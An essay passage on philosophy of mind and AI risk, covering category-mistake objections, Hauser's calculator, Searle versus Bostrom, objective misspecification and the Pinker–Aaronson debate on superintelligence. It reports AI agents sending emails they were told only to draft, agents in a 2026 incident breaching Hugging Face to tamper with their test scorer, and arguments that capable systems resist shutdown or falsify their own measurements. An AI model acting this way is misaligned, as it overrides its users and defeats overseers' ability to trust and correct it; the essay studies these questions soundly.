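People who now call the comparison a category mistake may be making any of three objections. One is that mental words apply only to living beings. This goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind or is conscious. He made a similar remark about thinking. We learn the word "pain" together with crying, flinching and being comforted. It makes no sense to ask whether a stone is in pain, because nothing a stone does could count as showing pain or hiding it.

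The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed this idea in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They criticized scientists for writing that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. They argued that people do these things, and that crediting the brain with them confuses a part with the whole. They called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In their view, it makes no sense to say either that a brain decides or that it doesn't. By similar reasoning, the case for describing a computer in these terms is even weaker, since a brain at least belongs to an animal that gets tired, wants things and can be hurt.

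This objection is convincing for "in pain" and "hungry", but less so for mental words in general. Wittgenstein's phrase "behaves like" makes the boundary depend on behaviour, so it can't exclude every possible machine in advance. Today's chatbots resemble people in conversation and in little else, and he gives no rule for how much resemblance is enough. The fallacy Bennett and Hacker describe is about parts, so it is a reason not to say that a robot's processor sees the door, but not a reason to deny that the whole robot does. To exclude the robot as well, they need the further claim that only living creatures are the right kind of whole.

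Words can also be less restrictive than they seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ofra Magidor argued in 2013 that "green" doesn't require a physical object. A philosopher can sensibly say that an after-image is green, so the word requires only something with a colour. Mathematicians call some polynomials prime, although polynomials aren't numbers. "Hungry" probably does require a creature that needs food. "Calculates" may require only something that works out answers by a procedure, and anyone who says it also requires a living subject needs to explain why.

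### A car and a runner

Two things can differ in kind and still share a scale, as long as the scale measures something they both have. It is not a category mistake to say that a car on a motorway is faster than any sprinter. Speed is distance divided by time, whether an engine or legs produce the motion. The comparison holds even though the verb "run" has different senses for the two, since a parked car is running if its engine is on.

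Other words we use about runners don't apply to cars. A car is never out of breath, and it never wins through determination. These words describe a body under strain or a person's attitude to the race, which a speedometer doesn't measure.

Some mental terms describe results that anyone can check without knowing how they were produced, such as getting a sum right, finding a checkmate in four moves or translating a contract without errors. People and machines can be compared on the same scale for these results. Other terms, such as "homesick", "embarrassed" and "relieved", describe how things are for someone or what someone cares about, which correct answers don't measure.

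"Understand" covers both answering new questions correctly and grasping what the words mean. These usually go together in people, so we have rarely needed to separate them. "Intelligent" also covers both results and comprehension, and results on different tasks may not add up to a single quantity. Calling a program "more intelligent than most lawyers" can therefore be a sensible claim about how many faulty clauses it finds, but it will mislead anyone who assumes that the program also knows what a contract is.

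### One name for two properties

A different objection is that "intelligence" refers to one property in people and another in machines. In Ryle's example, the tide may be rising, hopes may be rising and the average age of death may be rising, but it would be a poor joke to say that three things are rising. It also makes no sense to ask whether hopes have risen further than the tide. If "intelligent" is like "rising", asking whether a machine is more intelligent than a person is equally pointless. This would explain why people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Searle's distinction between two senses of "intelligent" is one version of this objection.

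The cognitive scientist Don Norman, in *Beyond Human Categories*, takes the objection further. He argues that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) is a new kind of entity, because it is a specialist in everything and therefore also a generalist. He thinks it is wrong to ask whether it thinks, is conscious or has feelings, since these are questions about people and animals, and scientists can't explain such things even in people. But we can tell that a dog is frightened without a scientific theory of fear, and Norman himself calls AI knowledgeable, naive and eager to please. He once told some AI agents to draft replies to his emails but not to send them. They sent them anyway, agreeing on his behalf to things he didn't want to do. He didn't need new vocabulary to explain that the agents hadn't done what he told them.

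Ryle's joke also provides a rough test for different senses. If a word has a different sense for each of two things, applying it to both at once sounds absurd, as in "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair". "Kasparov and Deep Blue both looked several moves ahead" doesn't sound absurd, but "Kasparov and Deep Blue both dreaded the endgame" does. Perhaps that is only because we are sure Deep Blue dreaded nothing, and not because "dreaded" changes sense. The test suggests that some mental words apply to people and machines in the same sense, but it doesn't settle whether "think" is one of them.

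### Hauser's calculator

The philosopher Larry Hauser tackled that question in 1991 with a short argument about his pocket calculator, which he called Cal. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, present it together with a reply by the computer scientist William Rapaport:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Most people accept both premises but reject the conclusion. They can avoid the conclusion by showing that "calculates" has different meanings in the two premises. Hauser considers four arguments for this, each based on the claim that real calculation requires something Cal lacks.

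The first objection is that calculating requires consciousness. Hauser replies that we can't observe anyone else's consciousness, so by this standard we couldn't know that other people calculate either, and it would be unfair to apply the standard only to machines. He gives much the same answer about free will, since our main evidence for it comes from looking inward. Another objection is that computers only do what we tell them. Rapaport points out that on many calculators you can raise a number to a power by pressing the multiplication key and then pressing "=" repeatedly, a trick that the instructions often don't mention.

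Intentionality is harder to dismiss. Hauser suspects that Searle's objection, that the symbols mean nothing to the machine, repeats the point about consciousness unless someone can say what observable difference the lack of meaning makes. The philosopher Fred Dretske had suggested one such difference. A person's word "dog" is about dogs partly because seeing or hearing dogs can prompt the person to use it, and a computer's symbols have no such connection with the world. Hauser objects that Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear, and those words surely meant something to her. Nobody can see or hear the number two. If being able to count things is enough to give numerals their meaning, he thinks Cal's numerals have meaning because Cal can count key presses. Rapaport says a calculator can't count key presses, but he finds a better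 connection, between the numerals on its buttons and display and the internal states that stand for numbers.

The last suggestion is that thinking requires a range of connected abilities, and Cal has only one. Hauser imagines programming his laptop, Sparky, to do sums by exactly the same method as Cal. It would be strange to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't merely because Sparky can also do other things.

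Rapaport replied that the argument works only in a weak sense of "thinking". If thinking means having at least one mental ability, Cal thinks, but this is unsurprising. If it means having all or most of them, roughly enough to pass Turing's test, then the first premise is false, because Cal can't set itself a problem, interpret its own answer or say what adding is. Hauser answered that a difference in degree is not a difference in meaning. Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. He added that the stronger sense would exclude his cat, who knows where her food bowl is but couldn't pass Turing's test. A passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* fits Hauser's view. It likens thinking to fencing and skating, as a group of skills that people can have to high or low degrees.

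Hauser is more convincing about meaning. Rapaport himself describes a spectrum of thinking with humans at one end and calculators nearer the other, and a spectrum is a range of degrees of one thing. But Hauser doesn't win much by this. In his broad sense, "Cal thinks" tells us nothing that "Cal calculates" didn't, and most people who say that calculators don't think aren't denying that they do sums. (Searle and Dretske did deny it, which Hauser found amazing.)

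His first premise is also less obvious than it looks. Digging is exercise, and a steam shovel digs, but it doesn't follow that a steam shovel gets exercise. "Digging is exercise" sounds obvious because we imagine a person with a spade, and "calculating is thinking" may sound obvious for a similar reason. Hauser could reply that we know the steam shovel lacks a body that exercise could strengthen, but nobody has told him what Cal lacks. Ryle's account suggests an answer that doesn't depend on anything hidden, which is that Cal takes no care over its sums and can't learn from a mistake. It is therefore more like the boy thinking about cricket than the boy working out the problem. That would be a reason to say that Cal doesn't think, but it wouldn't apply to a machine that did learn from its mistakes.

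### Competing on different terms

The remaining objection is about what people are like rather than what words mean. In the University of Western Australia's February 2026 article, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger call the comparison a "category error" because it sets a machine against an individual taking a test. They argue that human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and groups can outperform their most capable members. Language models also don't learn from humanity as a whole, since people speak more than 7,000 languages but about 80% of online content is in ten of them.

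Ryle's example of the University is a good argument for this objection. Someone who claims that machines have overtaken human intelligence because a chatbot beats most students in an exam is like a visitor who judges the whole University after seeing one college.

This is a fair criticism of such announcements, but it doesn't show that the comparison makes no sense. Cars and runners don't compete on the same terms either, but someone who needs to reach the next town can still compare their speeds. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also compare humans and machines themselves. They say that the idea of AI surpassing human intelligence is more hype than insight until machines can take part in collective, embodied and ethical thinking, and that there is no evidence they can. If the two couldn't be compared, denying that AI will surpass us would make no more sense than asserting it. They are actually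 claiming that machines are far behind on what matters most, and new evidence could support or undermine that claim.

Thinking of intelligence as collective doesn't clearly exclude machines, either. Norman endorses the view of Jiajie Zhang, a researcher in biomedical informatics, that intelligence is increasingly spread across people, writing, institutions and digital tools, and concludes that we should treat AI as one more part of this network. On that view, it is hard to say whether libraries and software should count on humanity's side or AI's in a contest between them, since both depend on these resources. The collective standard also suits only some questions. A whole research community is the right standard for asking whether AI could replace science as an institution, but not for asking whether it could replace one translator.

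### Can submarines swim?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, a difference that comes from the history of English rather than from engineering. Someone who already knows how fast, deep and far a submarine can go would learn nothing more about it by deciding whether it "swims". On this view, whether machines "think" is likewise a question about how we use a word. Turing predicted that usage would change by the end of the twentieth century, and that people would then speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

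Dijkstra's remark works well for "calculate", because people who ask whether a device can calculate usually want to know what sums it can do. It works for "think" only if nothing is left to find out once we know everything the machine can do. Some behaviourists would say nothing is left, but that is a theory of the mind and needs an argument. Someone who knew every answer a chatbot would ever give might still want to know whether it could suffer, or whether its words meant anything to it. Changing the language wouldn't answer these questions, just as agreeing not to say that fish feel pain wouldn't change how much pain, if any, they feel.

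We also use mental words to predict what someone will do. Rapaport mentions a "calculator", attributed to Dijkstra, that is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. Cal and the card give the same answer to that sum, but only Cal can also add 2 and 4. Rapaport suspects that the boundary of thinking lies somewhere between devices that carry out a procedure and objects that merely have the answer written on them. Similarly, a client who hears that a program "understands" contracts will expect it to handle a clause it hasn't processed before. She can test that by giving it one, even if she doubts that "understands" is the right word.

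## Does danger from AI require real understanding or real motives?

In October 2014, Searle reviewed books by two Oxford philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi, in his New York Review of Books essay "What Your Computer Can't Know". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warns that machines far more capable than people could end up destroying us. Searle thought there was no such danger, because computers don't want anything.

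### Searle's argument in premises

His argument against Bostrom comes to this:

1. A superintelligent computer could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had real malicious motives.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious, and running a program doesn't make them so.
4. Therefore superintelligent computers will not set out by themselves to destroy us.

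For the third premise Searle relied on the Chinese room and on his view that computation is observer-relative.

Searle conceded a good deal to his critics. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), quotes Searle's reply to the question of why the right behaviour isn't enough. Searle said that for many purposes it is enough, and that it doesn't matter whether a computer that flies aeroplanes, drives cars or wins at chess is conscious. He could also easily imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they could recognize. He accepted that engineers might one day build an artificial brain with the causal powers of a real one. That brain would be conscious, so his reassurance about computers wouldn't apply to it.

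In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the civic studies scholar Peter Levine restates the argument sympathetically. He writes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs, and that if we change their instructions to stay in charge, they won't know we are subjugating them and won't object. He thinks the remaining danger is that people will misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

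Searle and Levine consider two ways a machine might kill people. Someone might use it to kill them, or it might decide to kill them for its own reasons. They leave out the possibility that people build a machine to do something else and it kills them while doing it. Software already causes harm this way on a smaller scale. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million, though nobody at the firm intended this and the program had no motives.

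### What Bostrom assumed about consciousness

The Knight Capital example comes from a 2015 reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the safety of advanced AI. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* argues that Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both mistook Bostrom's concern for a fear of evil robots. It also points to two passages in Bostrom's book that Searle didn't mention. In one, Bostrom says his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee. In the other, a footnote, he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, contrary to Searle, but says the question seems irrelevant to the book.

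These passages show that Searle's first premise is about a danger Bostrom wasn't describing, but they don't show that consciousness is irrelevant. If only conscious beings could outperform people in nearly every field, every superintelligence would have to be conscious, even though Bostrom's definition doesn't mention consciousness. He must also assume either that a machine can become that capable without consciousness or that engineers can build conscious machines.

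David Chalmers had made a similar argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He takes consciousness seriously and is best known for arguing that explaining behaviour doesn't explain it, but he sets it aside here. In a passage quoted by a commenter replying to Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), he proposes to measure intelligence purely by behaviour for the purposes of his argument. If machines produce apparently superintelligent results, he says, they will have a "transformative impact" on the world whether or not they are conscious.

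Chalmers gives a reason to think that consciousness doesn't matter to how much a machine changes the world, but a transformative impact could be good. We need another reason to expect the changes to be harmful.

### A dam and a dry river

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied to Brooks and others in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions whose expected results score well on an objective, which a human designer has presumably written. The designer may leave out something that people care about. Russell observed that if a system optimizes many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

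For example, suppose engineers write a program to run a dam that releases 100 units of water a day. The program can send the water through turbines, to farms, or down the river to a town that needs at least 30 units. The engineers instruct it to maximize daily income. In thousands of dollars, this is three times the square root of the units sent through the turbines plus four times the square root of the units sent to farms, so each extra unit sent to either one earns less than the one before. The engineers don't mention the river, because the town has always had plenty of water.

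| | Turbines | Farms | River | Income ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 16 | 75 | 25 |
| After some improvement | 23 | 41 | 36 | 40 |
| Highest possible income | 36 | 64 | 0 | 50 |

At first everyone is pleased, because income has risen from $25,000 to $40,000 and the town still has enough water. But as long as any water remains in the river, the program can raise income a little more by moving it to the turbines or the farms. The last unit adds only about $250 to an income of nearly $50,000, but the program moves it anyway, because the objective gives no value to water left in the river. The town then has no water. If the engineers had told the program to leave at least 30 units in the river, the best income would still have been about $42,000.

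A less capable program that got stuck at $40,000 would have done the town no harm. The program doesn't need to know that the town exists to harm it, and consciousness wouldn't help the town unless it also gave the program a reason to care about the river.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a robot's objective depends on only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, as in the dam example, the robot could trade what remained of a missing attribute for more of something in the objective.

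This isn't always bad. If a concrete channel guaranteed the town 30 units whatever the program did, the program would still push the river to its minimum, but the town would be fine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions for disaster. Roughly, suppose people can't stay at any fixed level of well-being while one attribute grows or shrinks without limit. If an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, optimizing the objective will eventually push well-being below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and community well-being. The total benefit rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

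An objective can also be wrong even if it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that sets two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting rated 0 makes two trains crash. The program rates the first three settings as people do but gives the crash 1.0, so it would pass a test that tolerated disagreement on a quarter of the settings. They prove that if people rate no outcome as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong rating can let through a program that would bring about the worst outcome. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a program.

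Searle could reply that he never denied any of this, since a badly programmed dam is an engineering mistake, like a badly built one, and not a rebellion. We can usually switch off a faulty machine, but Russell's second point gives a reason to doubt that this will always work. He argued that any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because it needs both to succeed at its task. If operators might switch the dam program off for a day, any plan that keeps it running will earn $50,000 more than one that doesn't. The psychologist Steven Pinker is right that being smart is different from wanting something, but this argument requires only that the program has a task and can work out what might stop it from completing that task. Levine's point that a computer wouldn't object to new instructions is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because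 a program can choose a plan that prevents anyone from changing its instructions without resenting the change.

The dam program in the example cannot do this because it can only move water. Russell's second point applies to a system that can also make plans about its operators and carry them out.

### Rooks on the c-file

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Searle's conclusion fails even if Searle is right about consciousness. Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program might in principle reproduce all of a human brain's outward behaviour. Such a duplicate would contain structures that functioned as beliefs and desires, even if it had no experiences. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires. The "z" stands for "zombie", the philosophers' word for an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but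 isn't conscious. If a woman can come to want to wipe out humanity, her computer duplicate can come to z-want the same thing, and its actions would be just as deadly as hers.

For readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched, Häggström gives a chess example. Modern chess programs adjust how they score positions by playing many fast games against versions of themselves. A program might come to give high scores to certain positions with both of its rooks on the c-file, and then keep moving them there, without any programmer having told it to. For Searle this is only a z-desire, but the opponent has to respond to the moves whether or not the desire is real.

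Häggström then turns to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it from turning the galaxy into paperclips, so it forms a z-desire to get rid of them. Häggström asks why it couldn't form this z-desire if a chess program can form one about rooks.

The chess example shows that a program can acquire an aim that nobody wrote into it. It doesn't show that anyone can build a machine able to defeat humanity, or that such a machine would have a task as crude as making paperclips. Häggström removes one reason for thinking the paperclip story impossible, but other objections remain. Searle might also say that someone who copies a brain has programmed whatever the copy does, but a person who copied a peaceful woman's brain and got a murderous machine would hardly have programmed it to kill.

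Searle wrote that the inner processes matter when building an artificial brain, and that if they are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard replies that this is backwards, because behaviour is what makes AI dangerous. This is a little unfair to Searle, who was explaining how to make a mind, and good behaviour may be poor evidence that someone has made one. But Hibbard is right to emphasise behaviour when the concern is safety. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without anyone thinking it first had to find out whether they were conscious.

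Hibbard also describes dangers that don't involve malice. A machine might delude itself about what it observes, much as the dam program could report a record income after tampering with the meter. It might also modify whatever approves of its actions, including people. He expects that people competing with one another will use superintelligent machines as tools, and that the competition will make them careless about these dangers.

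### Can a goal be described without a mind?

These replies use words such as "aim", "prefer" and "choose", which may seem to bring back the mental life that Searle denied. MIRI answers that we can use such words as shorthand or paraphrase them away. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controlled a robotic knight that could crush you, you would care which outcomes Deep Blue tended to bring about and how well it did so, not whether it was literally playing chess. Searle had said in the review that it wasn't, because nobody can literally play chess without being conscious of playing.

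Cross and colleagues offer a mathematical paraphrase. They start with a set of possible states of the world, the probability of each state and a number that rates it. An optimizer is then any process that changes the probabilities in a certain way as its power increases:

- With no power, it leaves the probabilities as they were.
- More power never lowers the average rating that we should expect.
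- As its power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with ratings close to the highest possible.

The definition also includes a condition on the expected rating, which follows from the third condition whenever the ratings have upper and lower limits. The definition does not refer to consciousness, beliefs or desires. "Target" and "power" are names for parts of the mathematics.

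One kind of optimizer multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg), where k is the optimizer's power and g is the state's rating, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the railway program works this way and all four switch settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, about 70% when k is 10, and over 99% when k is 50. Someone who knew the program's ratings could therefore predict the crash without holding any view about the program's mind.

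When a chess program's plan is blocked, it searches for another way to win. A marble rolling to the lowest point of a smooth bowl may also seem to fit such a definition, but it stops if a ridge is in its way. This difference can also be seen in behaviour, and it matters to anyone trying to stop the machine.

Working out which goal a system has is harder. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. A program that makes a bad chess move, for example, may be trying to win but playing badly, or it may be trying to lose. With people, we usually settle this by assuming they are fairly competent and asking them what they are doing. Both methods can mislead us, but neither normally requires a theory of consciousness.

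Investigators did something similar after a security breach in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), the agents most often joined the attack to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

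Searle left out this possibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and the reasons Greenblatt lists don't include ill will towards Hugging Face. The breach was very far from destroying humanity, and it doesn't show that a machine could. But the investigators could say what the agents were trying to achieve without deciding whether they were conscious.

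Such explanations may be wrong, as people's accounts of their own motives often are, but others can test them. If the agents really were trying to beat the scorer, for instance, changing how the scorer works should change what they do. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" lead to serious misbehaviour by AI agents and how training and deployment produce them. The quotation marks leave open whether these are real motives, but engineers could use the findings to change the training either way.

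### Would a machine without understanding be too weak to be dangerous?

Searle's conclusion has another possible defence. A machine would seemingly have to understand people and electricity to mislead a government or take control of a power grid. If machines understand nothing, they may never be capable enough to be a serious threat, whatever their goals.

Searle couldn't argue this way, because he thought a machine without any mental life could still behave exactly like a person. To use this defence, someone must think that consciousness has a function in human thinking that no unconscious process could perform.

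MIRI concedes that a machine might need consciousness to plan and to model other minds as well as we do, since we don't know what problem consciousness evolved to solve, or whether it is just a side effect of something else. But this doesn't rescue Searle's argument. If planning at a human level requires consciousness, then any machine that plans at that level is conscious, and by his own standard it could have real motives. If it doesn't require consciousness, an unconscious machine could do it. Either way, what matters is whether anyone can build such a machine, and Searle had already allowed that engineers might build a conscious one.

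MIRI compares the question to staying safe around bears. We can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether it is conscious. Learning that it is conscious would affect how we ought to treat it for its own sake, but probably wouldn't change the safety advice.

If "understanding" means only the ability to handle new cases, a lack of it limits what a machine can do. A program that copes only with situations like those in its training will probably fail at a long plan against people who keep changing their defences. We find out how serious this limit is by testing the program on unfamiliar problems. The Chinese room is no help here, because Searle stipulated that the man's answers were as good as a native speaker's.

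Poor understanding in this sense can also cause harm. Knight Capital's software lost $440 million by continuing to make trades that any trader in the building would have recognized as a mistake. A machine with a limited grasp of its situation is less likely to outmanoeuvre its owners, but more likely to make a disastrous mistake that a person would have noticed. How much harm it does depends largely on what people have put it in charge of.

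### No cleverer than a toaster

Floridi, the other author Searle reviewed, agreed with him that computers don't think. In October 2016 both men spoke at the same conference, and Floridi told the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid that he was worried precisely because computers are not intelligent. Ny Tid's *Intelligence in the time of the bullshit* reports that both accepted that a conscious machine was possible in theory, but thought we would first have to learn how our own brains produce consciousness.

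Floridi had explained his concern two years earlier, in a letter to The New York Review of Books about Searle's review. He wrote that ordinary devices "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks and can replace us without understanding anything. They succeed largely because we have rebuilt the world to suit them. He told Ny Tid that people often act as the interface that makes a machine successful, such as when they scan their shopping at a till. The scanner doesn't have to recognize a tin of soup, because someone holds the tin up to it.

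Machines without understanding may still come to matter, because people can change their surroundings to suit them. A delivery robot that can't cope with steps becomes much more useful once a city replaces its steps with ramps. The robot understands no more than it did before, but the city now depends on it. To estimate what a machine will be able to do, we therefore have to know how far people will go to accommodate it, as well as how clever it is.

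Floridi fears that a world arranged for machines will be worse for people. He described a city where the station car park accepted payment only by credit card through a smartphone. This caused difficulty for students and others on low incomes who had no credit card, and older people without a smartphone could no longer park there. Another city used a mobile app to find holes in its roads. The app recorded the most holes in wealthy areas, where more people had smartphones, so the city spent its money improving good roads and neglected the worst ones. This resembles Russell's problem on a smaller scale, because the city acted on the number of recorded holes, which included few from roads that few smartphone users drove on.

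These cases support Bostrom less than they might seem to. In his letter, Floridi distinguished the devices he had in mind from "unrealistic" artificial intelligence, and he blamed the harm on careless planning by people, who could plan better. Someone can therefore share his worries and still think a machine takeover is science fiction. Searle's published reply disputed Floridi's theory of information but did not address this worry about machines.

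Ned O'Gorman, who studies communication at the University of Illinois, agreed with Searle that computers have no psychological life, but wasn't reassured. He wrote in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that the greater danger is already here, because we often behave as though computers believe and desire things. Searle's distinction between real and apparent understanding is more useful against this danger than against Bostrom's. A doctor who thinks a program understands her patients may stop checking its advice. She would be more careful if she thought of it as a calculator, which gives the right answer only when given the right figures.

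## Can human and machine intelligence be placed on one scale?

People often shorten Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to "far more intelligent than we are". The shorter phrase treats intelligence as a single quantity that people and machines can have in different amounts. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies this. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a June 2022 post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, contains Pinker's essay on the subject and Aaronson's reply. They discussed GPT-3, then a well-known language model, and whether larger models of the same kind would lead to artificial general intelligence.

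Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. A goal isn't intelligent or unintelligent in itself, so it has to come from outside, as natural selection gave people a desire for comfort and status. No physical system can foresee everything about its environment. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

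He therefore calls human intelligence "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems". An engineer who wants a good translator, or a machine to empty the dishwasher, has no reason to copy a mind that evolved for other purposes. He says nobody cares whether the best driving program would also make a good babysitter.

Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, pointed out that the basketball example is about strategies, while intelligence belongs to whatever comes up with them. The same player can work out how to win under either set of rules, and can also drive and look after a child. Pinker is right that these are different kinds of success, but whether each one needs its own kind of intelligence depends on how a particular mind or machine works.

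### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, such an AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson added equally fast versions of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies of each. He argued that if we would call these AIs superintelligent, then whether anyone can build them is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

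Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker wasn't sure that a machine that made such pronouncements in seconds should be called superintelligent. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, answered that a superintelligence needn't be perfect in every field, and that a machine that came up with relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence". Pinker wants it to describe a mechanism that does particular things in particular ways, while Aaronson only needs us to agree that these AIs would change the world.

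Pinker also doubted that speed would help much. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a faster search doesn't get much further. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a search that is a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten digits longer, because 2^10 is 1,024. Scientists make progress by searching the small region where the true theory is likely to be, which Pinker said takes better thinking, not just faster thinking. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because he had assumed that the AI was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts before he made it faster.

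That answers the point about searching, but leaves open how much more Einstein would have discovered in a thousand years. Aaronson allowed that it might not be much, though he thought this was a radical view that shouldn't be the default. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less confident. He expected that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution would produce thousands of mediocre papers. He thought a sped-up Einstein might write the great papers of 1905 within a day and finish general relativity within a week, but that nobody could be sure how much more would follow.

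Pinker also argued that science has to wait for experiments. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, had made the same argument and called the opposite view "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading everything written about them, and experiments on living cells take time however clever the experimenter is. Aaronson had already granted that his AI Einstein would have to wait a long time for results. How much this matters depends on the field. Araújo argued that the theories behind special relativity were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years earlier. But testing a new cancer drug requires giving it to patients and waiting to see whether they survive.

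### The general factor in people

A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson passed on a question from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker has defended the use of IQ tests, which seem to measure the kind of single quantity he was now rejecting. Constantin asked whether that quantity would still make sense at levels well above any that people have reached.

The case for such a quantity starts with the psychologist Charles Spearman's observation that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better than average on others, such as arithmetic or spatial puzzles. Given many people's scores on many tests, a statistician can calculate the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among people. If ten tests were unrelated, the best combination would account for only 10% of the variation. If every pair had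 a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, it would account for 37%. Psychologists call the shared component the general factor, or g. Legg and Hutter describe a popular view that puts g at the top of a hierarchy with more specialized abilities below it, so someone can have a high g and also an especially good musical sense.

The calculation of g uses only differences between people. Nearly every adult can recognize a friend across the street, which engineers found very hard to program. But if everyone passes a test, the scores don't vary, and the test contributes nothing to g. We can therefore learn from a high g how someone compares with other people, but very little about what human minds can do that other things can't.

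The g factor doesn't explain how minds work, either. Pinker compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work. He thinks g probably reflects the general efficiency of the brain, including how much neural tissue it has and how fast that tissue transmits signals.

The IQ scale can't be extended far beyond people because it is based on their ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and adjust the scale so that a score of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2%. An IQ of 1,000 wouldn't correspond to a rank in any real population. Another problem is that people with a good memory for digits tend to have other abilities too, but this may not be true of computers. Pinker points out that old-fashioned programs could beat people at several parts of an IQ test, including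 recalling strings of digits, multiple-choice vocabulary and analogies, yet none of this helps a program drive a car.

We might still extrapolate whatever causes the differences in people's intelligence, such as larger or faster brains. Aaronson asked Pinker to imagine something that surpassed von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann surpassed the average person. He saw no reason to think humans are close to the physical limit, because our brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and our ancestors gained nothing from being good at algebraic number theory. This is a reasonable argument that better minds are possible, but it rests on biology and physics and doesn't depend on the discovery of g.

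### Superman and the computer

Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognize Superman. But no single kind of physiology provides all these powers, and machines that fly and machines that take X-rays use different technologies. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" likewise comes from our imagination rather than from an understanding of how things work.

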